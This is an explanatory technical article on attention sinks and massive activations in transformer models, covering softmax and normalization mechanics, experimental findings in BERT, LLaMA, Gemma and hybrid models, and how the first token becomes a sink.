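# Attention sinks, massive activations and high-norm tokens in transformers

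## How attention and normalization work in a transformer

Attention sinks and massive activations are two patterns found in trained transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models and many image models. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of the network's attention although it carries little meaning. A massive activation is an internal value hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones, and it usually occurs at the same token. Research on image models more often refers to high-norm tokens, which are tokens whose vectors are unusually long. Researchers disagree about whether these patterns are useful or are by-products of the design. Much of the disagreement centers on two parts of the transformer, the softmax function inside attention and the normalization step before each block.

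### Tokens, channels and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Many models also put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each position in that list is called a channel. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and vectors with 5,120 channels for Beam, the company's open-weight language model.

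The vectors pass through a stack of layers (52 in Beam), each with two blocks. The attention block moves information from one token to another. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to widen it, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original width. In the original transformer, from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues' *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the vector went from 512 channels to 2,048 and back. Most of Beam's layers have 256 small feed-forward networks that do the same job, and send each token to 8 of them.

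Each block computes an update and adds it to the token's vector rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus the output of every block so far, and whatever a block adds stays there until a later block adds its negative. The paper also points out that no channel is special by design, since rotating the whole space and the weight matrices to match would give a model that behaves identically. So if a few channels in a trained model hold enormous values, those channels were singled out by training rather than by the architecture.

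### How a head computes attention

Each attention block consists of heads, which run the same kind of calculation in parallel with different learned weights. Beam has 48 heads per layer, or 2,496 in total. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the purpose of attention with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." A useful vector for "it" needs information from "chicken", which appears several tokens earlier.

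To fetch that information, a head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and gets three short vectors, with 128 numbers each in Beam. The query represents the token that needs information. The key represents a token as a possible source. The value is the content that the source supplies. The head then scores every source *j* by taking the dot product of the query with that source's key (multiply matching entries, add up the results) and dividing by the square root of *dₖ*, the number of entries in a key:

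score *sⱼ* = *q* · *kⱼ* / √*dₖ*

Dividing by √*dₖ* keeps the scores in a sensible range. *Attention Is All You Need* explains in a footnote that if the entries of *q* and *k* were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance *dₖ*. With 128 entries, raw scores would typically be about 11 away from zero, and the division reduces that to about 1.

Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

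weight *wⱼ* = exp(*sⱼ*) / (exp(*s₁*) + … + exp(*sₙ*))

The head's result is the weighted sum of the values, *w₁v₁* + … + *wₙvₙ*. One more matrix stretches this result to the full width of the residual stream, and the block adds it in. Written for all tokens at once, with one row per token in the matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the whole calculation is

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*dₖ*) *V*

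Textbook diagrams usually present attention as concatenating the results of all heads, then multiplying by a final matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to computing each head's output separately and adding the outputs, so we can ask what a single head contributes.

A model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to that token, or it could copy the answer. The causal mask blocks this access by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. Since exp(−∞) is 0, those tokens get a weight of 0, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

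The first token can attend only to itself, so its softmax has a single term, exp(*s*) / exp(*s*), and the weight is 1 whatever the score. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) note in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that the first token is also the only one that every position can attend to. In a text of 1,000 tokens, all 1,000 positions can attend to the first token and only one can attend to the last.

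Image transformers are an exception because they usually have no causal mask. Beam is another exception because five out of six of its attention layers reach back only 512 tokens, so the first token soon drops out of range in those layers.

### The weights always sum to one

Suppose a head compares a query with 100 tokens and none of them is relevant, so every score is 0. Since exp(0) is 1, the exponentials sum to 100 and each token gets a weight of 0.01. The head still outputs the average of all 100 values.

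Lowering every score equally does not reduce the total attention, because softmax weights always sum to 1 and depend only on the differences between scores. If all 100 tokens had a score of −50, the factor exp(−50) would cancel from the numerator and denominator, and each token would still get a weight of 0.01. A weight of exactly zero requires a score of minus infinity, which the mask can supply but a dot product cannot.

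If we add one more token with a score of 10, its weight is 22,026 / 22,126, or about 99.5%, since exp(10) is about 22,026. The other hundred tokens share less than half a percent. In a short text, then, a modest lead in score is enough to get nearly all the weight. Against a million tokens with a score of 0, which is about as much text as Beam can take in at once, a token with a score of 10 would get only about 2%.

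Each source token contributes its attention weight times its value vector to the head's output. Keys and values come from different learned matrices, so a token can have a key that matches almost every query and a value vector close to zero.

In the example with 101 tokens, suppose the high-scoring token has a value vector of length 0.01 and the other values have length 1. The high-scoring token contributes 0.995 × 0.01, or roughly 0.01. The others have a combined weight of about 0.0045, so they contribute at most 0.0045, even if all their values point the same way. The weighted sum therefore has a length of at most 0.015. With equal weights on the 100 ordinary tokens, it could have been as long as 1. The head contributes almost nothing at that position, which researchers call a no-op, even though its weights still sum to one.

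### RMSNorm and the pre-norm update

A sum of a hundred block outputs can come out at almost any size, and training goes better when the numbers entering each block stay in a steady range. Transformers therefore rescale their vectors. Many current language models do it with RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich's *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). For a vector *h* with *d* channels and length ‖*h*‖,

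RMSNorm(*h*) = √*d* · *h* / ‖*h*‖

The full version also multiplies each channel by a learned gain, which can be folded into the next weight matrix. Without the gain, the result always has length √*d*, about 71.6 for Beam's 5,120 channels, so normalization preserves only the vector's direction. For example, the two-channel vectors (3, 4) and (3000, 4000) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13). An older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the channels first. Zhang and Sennrich found that models did about as well without that step and ran 7% to 64% faster.

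It matters a great deal where the normalization sits. The original transformer was post-norm: it added the update to the stream and then normalized the sum, so the stream itself went back to a standard size after every block. Most large language models are now pre-norm. If *F* stands for an attention or feed-forward block, the update is

new *h* = *h* + *F*(RMSNorm(*h*))

The block receives a normalized copy, and the stream carries on unnormalized.

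Pre-norm models are easier to train than post-norm models. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020) compared the two on German-to-English translation. The post-norm model needed a warm-up, an opening phase of very small learning steps. It scored about 34 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, with warm-up and 8.45 without it. The pre-norm model scored about 34 without warm-up.

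The drawback is that nothing in the formula limits the length of the stream. After *n* blocks, the stream is the token's first vector plus *n* block outputs. If those outputs had equal length and unrelated directions, their sum would be √*n* times as long as a single output, or about 10 times for the 104 blocks of a 52-layer model. If they all pointed the same way, their sum would be 104 times as long. For a simplified model at the start of training, Xiong and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of the stream after *l* layers lies between (1 + *l*/2)*d* and (1 + 3*l*/2)*d*. In the post-norm design, the expected squared length stays constant.

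In trained models, the length can grow much more than that, often by several orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers, according to *LayerRoPE* (2026). *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) offers a plausible reason for this growth. Every block takes the stream as its input, so its output would naturally point partly in the stream's direction.

Normalization removes this growth from the copy each block reads, so a block computes the same update for a vector of length 100 as for one of length 100,000 with the same direction. But the update turns the longer vector less. An update of length 10 at right angles to the stream turns a stream of length 10 by 45 degrees, and a stream of length 1,000 by about half a degree. If a token's vector becomes very long in an early layer, its direction will hardly change afterwards unless a later block writes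 an update of similar size.

McClendon and colleagues describe large magnitude as having almost no drawback in the forward direction, when the model computes its predictions. During training, however, a large vector weakens the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights. As the gradient passes back through a normalization step, it shrinks in proportion to the size of the vector there.

Developers try to limit this growth. Reflection AI normalizes each block's output as well as its input, and divides the running sum by the square root of the number of blocks so far. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes how Kimi K3, a 93-layer model, replaces the plain sum with a learned weighting of earlier outputs.

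### Perplexity and the three meanings of "artifact"

After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more, and a final matrix and softmax turn it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Perplexity measures how badly these probabilities fit real text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gave to the actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is usually the first check on whether a change harmed a model.

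That check matters for the word "artifact", which can mean three things when people apply it to sinks and massive activations, so findings that seem contradictory sometimes address different questions.

"Artifact" can mean something that a change of architecture removes. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained a pre-norm model with 7 billion parameters whose largest activation reached 3,818. When they rearranged the normalization and retrained the model from scratch, the largest activation was 92, and perplexity was nearly the same (10.0 against 10.1). In that model, the massive activations were therefore an artifact of where the normalization was placed.

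An artifact can also be something *without function in the trained model*, meaning that the model does as well as before if it is removed and nothing else changes. The overall scale of the residual stream is an example. Doubling every token's starting vector and every block's output doubles every vector in the stream, but each RMSNorm cancels the change, so the predictions stay the same. Massive activations do not reliably meet this definition. McClendon and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing them made models worse. This is consistent with the result from Sun and colleagues, because a model can come to depend during training on something that a differently built model never needs.

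An artifact can also be something that *misleads an observer*, whatever it does for the model. The head above put 99.5% of its weight on a token with a value close to zero, so a picture of its weights shows one token dominating even though that token adds next to nothing to the stream. This matters because people inspect attention weights to interpret models, and Vaswani and colleagues suggested early on that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats this mismatch as the defining property of a sink, so a token counts as one only if it gets far more attention than its contribution would explain.

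## What was found in language models

Researchers saw both patterns in language models years before the patterns had names. The early reports concern BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT has no causal mask and was trained to fill in hidden words. Its input usually consists of two passages, each followed by a special separator token.

### Separator tokens and outlier channels in BERT

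In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded the attention weights of all 144 BERT heads on 1,000 pieces of Wikipedia text. Each piece had up to 128 tokens, two of them separators. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received more than half of the attention, compared with the roughly 1/64 they would get if it were spread evenly.

Clark and colleagues doubted that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other tokens to read. A token that collects a summary should attend to the whole passage, but the separators put more than 90% of their attention on themselves and each other. Specialized heads also seemed to attend to the separator when their function did not apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs and finds the right verb 87% of the time, but for words that are not nouns, it attends mostly to the separator.

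"What Does BERT Look At?" suggested that attention to the separator is a no-op. As a check, the paper measured how strongly BERT's loss responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator also becomes high, changing that attention had very little effect on the loss. This supports the no-op reading for small changes, but doesn't show what would happen if the separator were removed.

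Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT Busters* that BERT depends heavily on a couple of channels. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm step that multiplies every channel by a learned factor and adds a learned bias. They looked for channels in which both the factor and the bias were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. The base version of BERT has two such channels out of 768, numbers 308 and 381.

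Setting their factors and biases to zero in all 12 layers changed only 48 of the model's roughly 110 million parameters, but it raised the loss on hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53, or perplexity from about 10 to about 93. Zeroing 48 randomly chosen LayerNorm parameters raised the loss only to 2.31.

When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the two channels after training BERT on a specific task, scores fell by up to 44 points. When they zeroed the channels before that training, the training made up for most of the damage, and no task's score fell by more than 2.9 points. So BERT relied on these channels but could learn these tasks nearly as well without them. When the team trained a smaller BERT from scratch, the outlier parameters began to stand out after about 50,000 steps, around the time the loss started to fall.

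### Why a sliding window of text fails

The name "attention sink" comes from work on managing the KV cache, where a language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them as it generates text. The cache keeps growing during a long conversation. An obvious way to limit its size is to keep only the entries for the most recent tokens.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, showed that many models predict text far worse when only the latest tokens are kept in the cache. They ran LLaMA2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, but only 5.40 with the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Perplexity rises as soon as the initial tokens leave the cache, even though they are by then a thousand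 tokens away and can hardly help to predict the next word.

This follows from the softmax formula. In the earlier example with 101 tokens, deleting the high-scoring token cuts the sum of exponentials from 22,126 to 100, so each remaining weight becomes about 221 times larger. A head that was adding almost nothing to the residual stream now adds a full-strength average of what remains in the window. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token receives heavy attention in nearly every layer after the second, so deleting it would affect many heads at once.

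Xiao and colleagues then replaced the first four tokens with line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, almost as low as with the original tokens, so the tokens' position matters far more than their meaning.

Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping four initial tokens, but in their tests one was often enough. Falcon-7B, MPT-7B and Pythia-12B did no worse with one than with four. LLaMA2-7B needed more: its perplexity was 3,360 with no initial tokens, 11.88 with one, 10.51 with two and 9.59 with four. Removing all the initial tokens did less damage to Falcon-7B, whose perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90. Xiao and colleagues think some models use several tokens as attention sinks because their training texts had no consistent first token. LLaMA2's developers added a BOS token before cutting the text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token.

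The resulting method, StreamingLLM, let several models process 4 million tokens with stable perplexity, and ran up to 22 times faster per token than recomputing the window for each new token. It does not extend the context a model can use, because it discards everything between the first few tokens and the current window.

If a model uses the first tokens as a sink only because it has nothing better, a token made for that purpose should work in their place. To test this, the team trained 160-million-parameter models from scratch, with and without an extra learned token at the start of every training text. The model with the extra token reached a perplexity of 18.01 when the cache held only that token and the recent text. The ordinary model reached 18.49 with one initial token in the cache and needed two to reach 18.05. The two models performed about equally well on seven standard benchmarks.

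However, the model with the dedicated token was no less dependent on a sink. Without any initial tokens in the cache, its perplexity was 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the ordinary model.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the residual stream in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They use "activation" to mean the value of one channel for one token after one layer. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. They describe this definition as loose, and the exact cut-offs are a matter of convenience.

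In LLaMA2-7B, the four largest activations in one example were about 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, compared with a median of 0.2. These massive activations always occur in the same two of the model's 4,096 channels, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token of the text and the first period or newline. A text with neither a period nor a newline has just two massive activations, both at the first token. They appear abruptly in layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and shrink in the last layers.

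In other models, massive activations occur in different channels and at somewhat different tokens. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur only at the first token, in channels 2100 and 4743. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also occur at words such as "and" and "of". The largest values in LLaMA2-70B exceed 15,000.

Sun and colleagues measured how much massive activations vary across 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6% of the mean. The standard deviation in LLaMA2-13B was about 1% of the mean. Ordinary activations vary by more than their average size. Massive activations are nearly the same for every text, so they can't carry much information about it.

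They then changed the massive activations at the layer where these first appear, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B made perplexity on Wikipedia text overflow to infinity. Average accuracy on five question sets fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, slightly below the roughly 40% expected from random guessing. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. But when they replaced each massive activation with its average over many texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%.

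*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* concludes that massive activations work as fixed biases, meaning constants that the model adds whatever the input. Replacing them with their average values barely changes performance, which is good evidence that they are fixed. Setting them to zero ruins performance, but this result is harder to interpret because it gives the later layers a first token unlike any that occurred in training. It shows only that the trained model cannot work without the constants.

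### Massive activations and outlier features

Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which engineers already knew from quantization. Quantization stores a model's numbers at low precision to save memory and time, for example as 8-bit integers with 256 possible values. Large values make this difficult. If one scale has to cover everything up to 2,622, neighboring steps are about 21 apart, and any value below about 10 rounds to zero. In the LLaMA2-7B example, nearly every activation except the hundred largest would round to zero.

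An outlier feature is a whole channel that is large at many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single value at one of a few tokens. In 2022 Tim Dettmers and colleagues defined an outlier feature as a channel whose magnitude exceeds 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. Using a version of that definition, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these channels had massive activations.

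BERT's two outlier channels look more like outlier features than massive activations, since Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values there for up to 95% of tokens. The two categories aren't completely separate, though. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in two channels of LLaMA2-13B, and other researchers had already found an outlier LayerNorm weight in one of them, channel 2100.

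### Which models depend on them

The zeroing experiments covered only two language models, both from LLaMA2. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated them on 18 models, with and without a BOS token. The table gives some of the resulting perplexities on Wikipedia text with the BOS token.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their mean |
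|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |

The result of setting massive activations to their mean held up well across models, but the result of setting them to zero did not. As far as perplexity can measure, massive activations have almost no function in GPT-2 and OPT-6.7B, but they clearly have one in the LLaMA and Mistral models.

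Owen and colleagues could not find a reliable way to predict which models zeroing massive activations would harm. There was a weak tendency for zeroing to do the most harm in models where the values rise sharply in the first few layers, stay flat, and drop at the end. It had little effect in Falcon-2-11B, where the values climb in several steps. That may be partly a limit of the method, which zeroes the activations only once, at the layer where they first appear, so later blocks could write them back.

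One of the 18 models, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations with or without a BOS token, although its predecessor OLMo-7B did. Three models from Google's Gemma family (Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B) had them only with a BOS token. These three models barely work without the token, so the absence of massive activations in that condition is weak evidence about normal use. Gemma-7B's perplexity, for example, was 6.40 with the token and 311 million without it.

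The re-analysis also found massive activations at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models, which weakened the rule about which tokens are affected. Some Gemma-3 values exceeded the maximum of the common 16-bit number format, about 65,500, so the models produced infinities.

### How common sinks are and when they appear

Early work on sinks relied on pictures of attention maps, which are hard to compare across thousands of heads. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced a measure that many later papers use. Let *A*(*i*, *k*) be the weight that token *i* puts on token *k* in one head, in a text of *T* tokens. The average attention to token *k*, over all tokens that can attend to it, is

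*α*(*k*) = [*A*(*k*, *k*) + *A*(*k*+1, *k*) + … + *A*(*T*, *k*)] / (*T* − *k* + 1)

A head counts as a sink head for token *k* if *α*(*k*) exceeds a threshold *ε*. For a model with *L* layers and *H* heads per layer, the sink ratio is the share of heads that pass:

sink ratio(*k*) = (number of heads with *α*(*k*) > *ε*) / (*L* × *H*)

They set *ε* to 0.3 and *T* to 64. If every token spread its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, the first token would receive about 0.07 on average, so a sink head gives it at least four times that. They admit that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. The ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, so comparisons only make sense at a fixed length.

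By this measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B are sink heads for the first token, compared with 97% in Mistral-7B, 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in the largest GPT-2. Sinks exist even in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. Tuning a model for chat changes the percentage little. It stays at 99% in LLaMA3-8B, and the largest drop among the four models tested was from 97% to 88%, in Mistral-7B.

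Attention sinks can also form on meaningless text. On random tokens, the ratio was still 91% for LLaMA3-8B and 75% for Mistral-7B. But when Gu and colleagues fed in one token repeated 64 times, the ratio fell to zero in the LLaMA and Mistral models. They prove that in these models identical tokens end up with identical vectors, so every position has massive activations and none stands out. The large GPT-2 model, which adds a different learned vector at each position, kept a ratio of 62%.

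In small LLaMA-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary matrices, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step training run, after 1 to 2 billion tokens of text, and then became more pronounced. Lower learning rates delayed them. Sinks did not form at all when the amount of training data was cut far enough while the number of steps stayed the same.

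These small models ended with a sink ratio of 18%, far below that of the commercial ones. A model with 1 billion parameters reached 45%. A version with sigmoid attention, which does not force the weights to sum to one, had almost no sinks.

### Recent models

Both patterns persist in recent models with public weights. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed massive activations in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families.

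Models that split their feed-forward blocks into many small networks, or experts, also have sinks. The survey by Su and colleagues reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B causes the model's performance to collapse. These three experts are the main source of the extreme values behind the model's sinks, and the model sends sink tokens to them with unusually high scores.

Some developers now design their models to prevent these patterns. According to the survey, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash include a learned term that absorbs spare attention. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, and LongCat-Flash was trained with a penalty on extreme activations.

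Hybrid models are a more demanding test because most of their layers replace softmax attention with linear attention or a similar method, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a list of earlier tokens. The model uses full attention only every few layers. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 12 such models from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters. They tracked the largest activation of the main sink token through the layers.

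The activation rises to a peak just before a full-attention layer and often falls afterwards. In ten research models with one full-attention layer in every twelve, the peak came immediately before full attention at least 99.4% of the time. As full attention becomes more frequent, the dips between peaks become shallower. In one design with 1.3 billion parameters, the level between peaks was 18% of the peak height with one full-attention layer in twelve, and 78% with one in three. When every layer uses full attention, the activation forms the long plateau known from LLaMA2-7B.

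The team also trained hybrids from scratch. In a model with 340 million parameters, the peak was visible after 1 billion training tokens, and when they moved the full-attention layer, the peak moved with it. Gating the output of full attention made the peaks much smaller but did not remove them, and the Qwen3.5 models, which use such gates, still show both peaks and plateaus. In six of the research hybrids, deleting the four largest values at the input of each full-attention layer lowered average accuracy by between 22% and 64% of its normal level.

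## How a first token becomes a sink, step by step

In LLaMA-style models, the first token usually becomes a sink within the first few layers. Attention passes the token's own value along without mixing in any others. An early feed-forward block turns this small difference from later tokens into massive activations, which the residual stream carries through the middle of the network. Before each later attention block, normalization reduces the token to almost the same vector in every text. Its key is therefore almost constant, and in many heads most queries match that key.

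### Attention leaves the first token's value unmixed

Since the first token can attend only to itself, only the value and output matrices matter there. If *Vᵢ* and *Oᵢ* are these matrices for head *i*, *H* is the number of heads and *h* is the token's normalized vector, the attention block adds the following to the stream:

(*O*₁*V*₁ + … + *O*_H *V*_H) *h*

The part in brackets consists only of trained weights, so the block applies the same linear map to the first token of every text, as Sun and colleagues point out in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. A later token instead receives weighted averages of several tokens' values.

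*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference makes the first token a sink. The first position also often holds the BOS token and has its own position code. To separate these three factors, the paper measured the sink ratio, with its usual threshold of 0.3, on 100 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens each.

The first experiment swapped the BOS token with the 16th token. In LLaMA2-7B, 76% of heads were then sink heads for BOS in its new position, and 92% were sink heads for the ordinary token that now came first (a head can count for both). The figures were 43% and 89% for LLaMA-3.2-3B. In Mistral-7B they were 64% and 17%, so the sink mostly moved with BOS.

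Next, Kiya and colleagues removed BOS and gave the first token's key the position encoding of a randomly chosen later position. All five models in this test use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. In a separate test, also without BOS, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer. The table gives the sink ratios.

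| Model | First token | First token with another position's rotation | 16th token | 16th token attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 93% | 93% | 0.7% | 84% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 92% | 91% | 0.1% | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 82% | 79% | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 73% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 3% | 15% | 4% | 15% |

Kiya and colleagues changed the position code only on the key side, where it hardly mattered. Forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself had a large effect in four of the five models and also gave that token massive activations. The forced token gained little in the fifth model, Mistral-7B, which has almost no sink at the first token without BOS. Applying the restriction only in layers 1 to 3 produced 90% to 93% of the sink ratio seen with all layers restricted, while applying it in the middle or late layers had no effect.

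Forcing a token to attend to itself changes both its attention pattern and its attention output. To separate these two effects, Kiya and colleagues used texts that repeat a single word. Attention can then spread over many positions, but every position has the same value, so the average equals the token's own value. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position. There was no sink because no position differed from the others. Gu and colleagues had already found that such texts produce no sink.

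Kiya and colleagues then put one different word in the first, second or third position. Massive activations appeared only at the start, before any two different values had mixed. In the two LLaMA models, 68% to 80% of heads became sink heads for the first token, compared with 42% to 55% in Qwen2-7B and 7% to 16% in Mistral-7B. In Pythia-1B it was below 1%, although forced self-attention had worked well in that model. They don't explain this difference.

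A later token's output is an average of vectors that went through the same matrices, and averaging preserves any component they all share. The fixed linear map therefore cannot fully explain how the first token becomes a sink. The first token must also differ in the part of its value that other tokens' values do not share, because averaging shrinks that part.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in LLaMA2-7B in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. They first blocked the eleventh token from attending to earlier tokens, which made it a sink. Then they left its attention unchanged and multiplied its attention output's deviation from the average value vector by a factor. This also made it a sink, and a larger factor made the sink stronger. Multiplying the entire output by the same factor did not make it a sink, so a large attention output alone isn't enough.

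The initial difference is modest. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, offer a simple model of it. Suppose that every value vector has length 1 and that any two have a cosine similarity of *c*. With attention weights *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, the expected squared length of the average is

*c* + (1 − *c*)(*p*₁² + … + *p*ₙ²)

For the first token, the sum of squares and the length are both 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens, the sum is 1/64, and if *c* is 0.3, the length is about 0.56. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the measured length after the first attention block fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 about 64 tokens later. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it fell only from 1.04 to 0.87.

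### A feed-forward block amplifies one direction

LLaMA-style models use a feed-forward block with two widening matrices, *gate* and *up*. Each entry of the widened vector belongs to one neuron. If neuron *i* has gate weights *gᵢ* and up weights *uᵢ*, its activation for the normalized vector *h* is

SiLU(*gᵢ* · *h*) × (*uᵢ* · *h*), where SiLU(*x*) = *x* / (1 + exp(−*x*))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. A third matrix, *down*, adds up the activations to give the block's output. Its entry *D*ₖᵢ determines how strongly neuron *i* writes to channel *k*.

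Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, SiLU changes little for the tokens that develop massive activations, so they replaced SiLU(*x*) with *x*. The output in channel *k* is then a sum of products of two terms that are both linear in *h*:

output*ₖ* ≈ Σᵢ *D*ₖᵢ (*gᵢ* · *h*)(*uᵢ* · *h*) = *h*ᵀ*Uₖh*, with *Uₖ* = Σᵢ *D*ₖᵢ *gᵢuᵢ*ᵀ

The value of *h*ᵀ*Uₖh* stays the same if we replace *Uₖ* with the average of itself and its transpose, *Sₖ* = (*Uₖ* + *Uₖ*ᵀ)/2. This matrix is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors *s*₁, *s*₂, … of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and the output becomes

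*h*ᵀ*Sₖh* = λ₁(*s*₁ · *h*)² + λ₂(*s*₂ · *h*)² + …

In the channels with massive activations, one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest. We can drop the other terms and write λ and *s* for the large eigenvalue and its eigenvector. RMSNorm gives *h* a length of √*d* (leaving aside the learned gain), so *s* · *h* equals √*d* cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. This gives

output*ₖ* ≈ λ(*s* · *h*)² = λ*d* cos² θ

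*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* prints the last expression as λ√*d* cos θ, but the squared form follows from the line before it.

LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 channels, so the squared cosine between *s* and a vector in a random direction averages 1/4,096. The block's output for such vectors therefore averages λ. It rises to 4,096λ for a vector that points along *s*, and is still 1,024λ for one at 60 degrees to it.

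The eigenvector *s* is nearly the same for all the channels with massive activations, so their activations become large together. The ratio between these activations stays almost fixed because it depends mainly on the channels' eigenvalues. The four largest values in the earlier LLaMA2-7B example are consistent with this, since 2,622/1,547 is about 1.69 and 802/477 is about 1.68.

Very few neurons produce most of the first token's massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues traced them to neuron 7890 in the second layer, which has unusually long gate and up weight vectors. The first token's vector aligns with the neuron's gate weights, while later tokens' vectors mostly don't. The neuron's output weights are close to zero for most channels but large for a few, including channel 2533, one of the two with massive activations. Mao and colleagues independently identified two neurons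 in the same layer, including 7890.

Mao and colleagues also found that the step depends heavily on a single input channel, which differs from model to model. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is channel 894 at the input of the second layer's feed-forward block. In one text of five random tokens, this channel was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. They also fed the block random numbers instead of a real token's vector. Massive activations appeared when they placed the largest number in channel 894, but not when they placed it in channel 0 or 1742.

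If the channel has value *x* and all other channels stay fixed, each neuron's gate and up terms grow in proportion to *x*. When *x* is large, SiLU passes the positive gate terms and suppresses the negative ones, so each neuron's contribution is either proportional to *x*² or almost zero. The output therefore approaches *x*² times a fixed vector. For channel 894, a single neuron accounts for 99.98% of the squared coefficients in that vector, and its output weights follow the same pattern as the massive activations.

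This derivation does not assume that SiLU leaves its input unchanged, which Mao and colleagues found roughly true in only one of six models, LLaMA2-7B. The cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output at the first token was 0.97 in that model, 0.30 in QwQ-32B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Quadratic growth therefore seems to apply more generally than the matrix *Sₖ*, although Mao and colleagues prove it only in the limit of large *x*.

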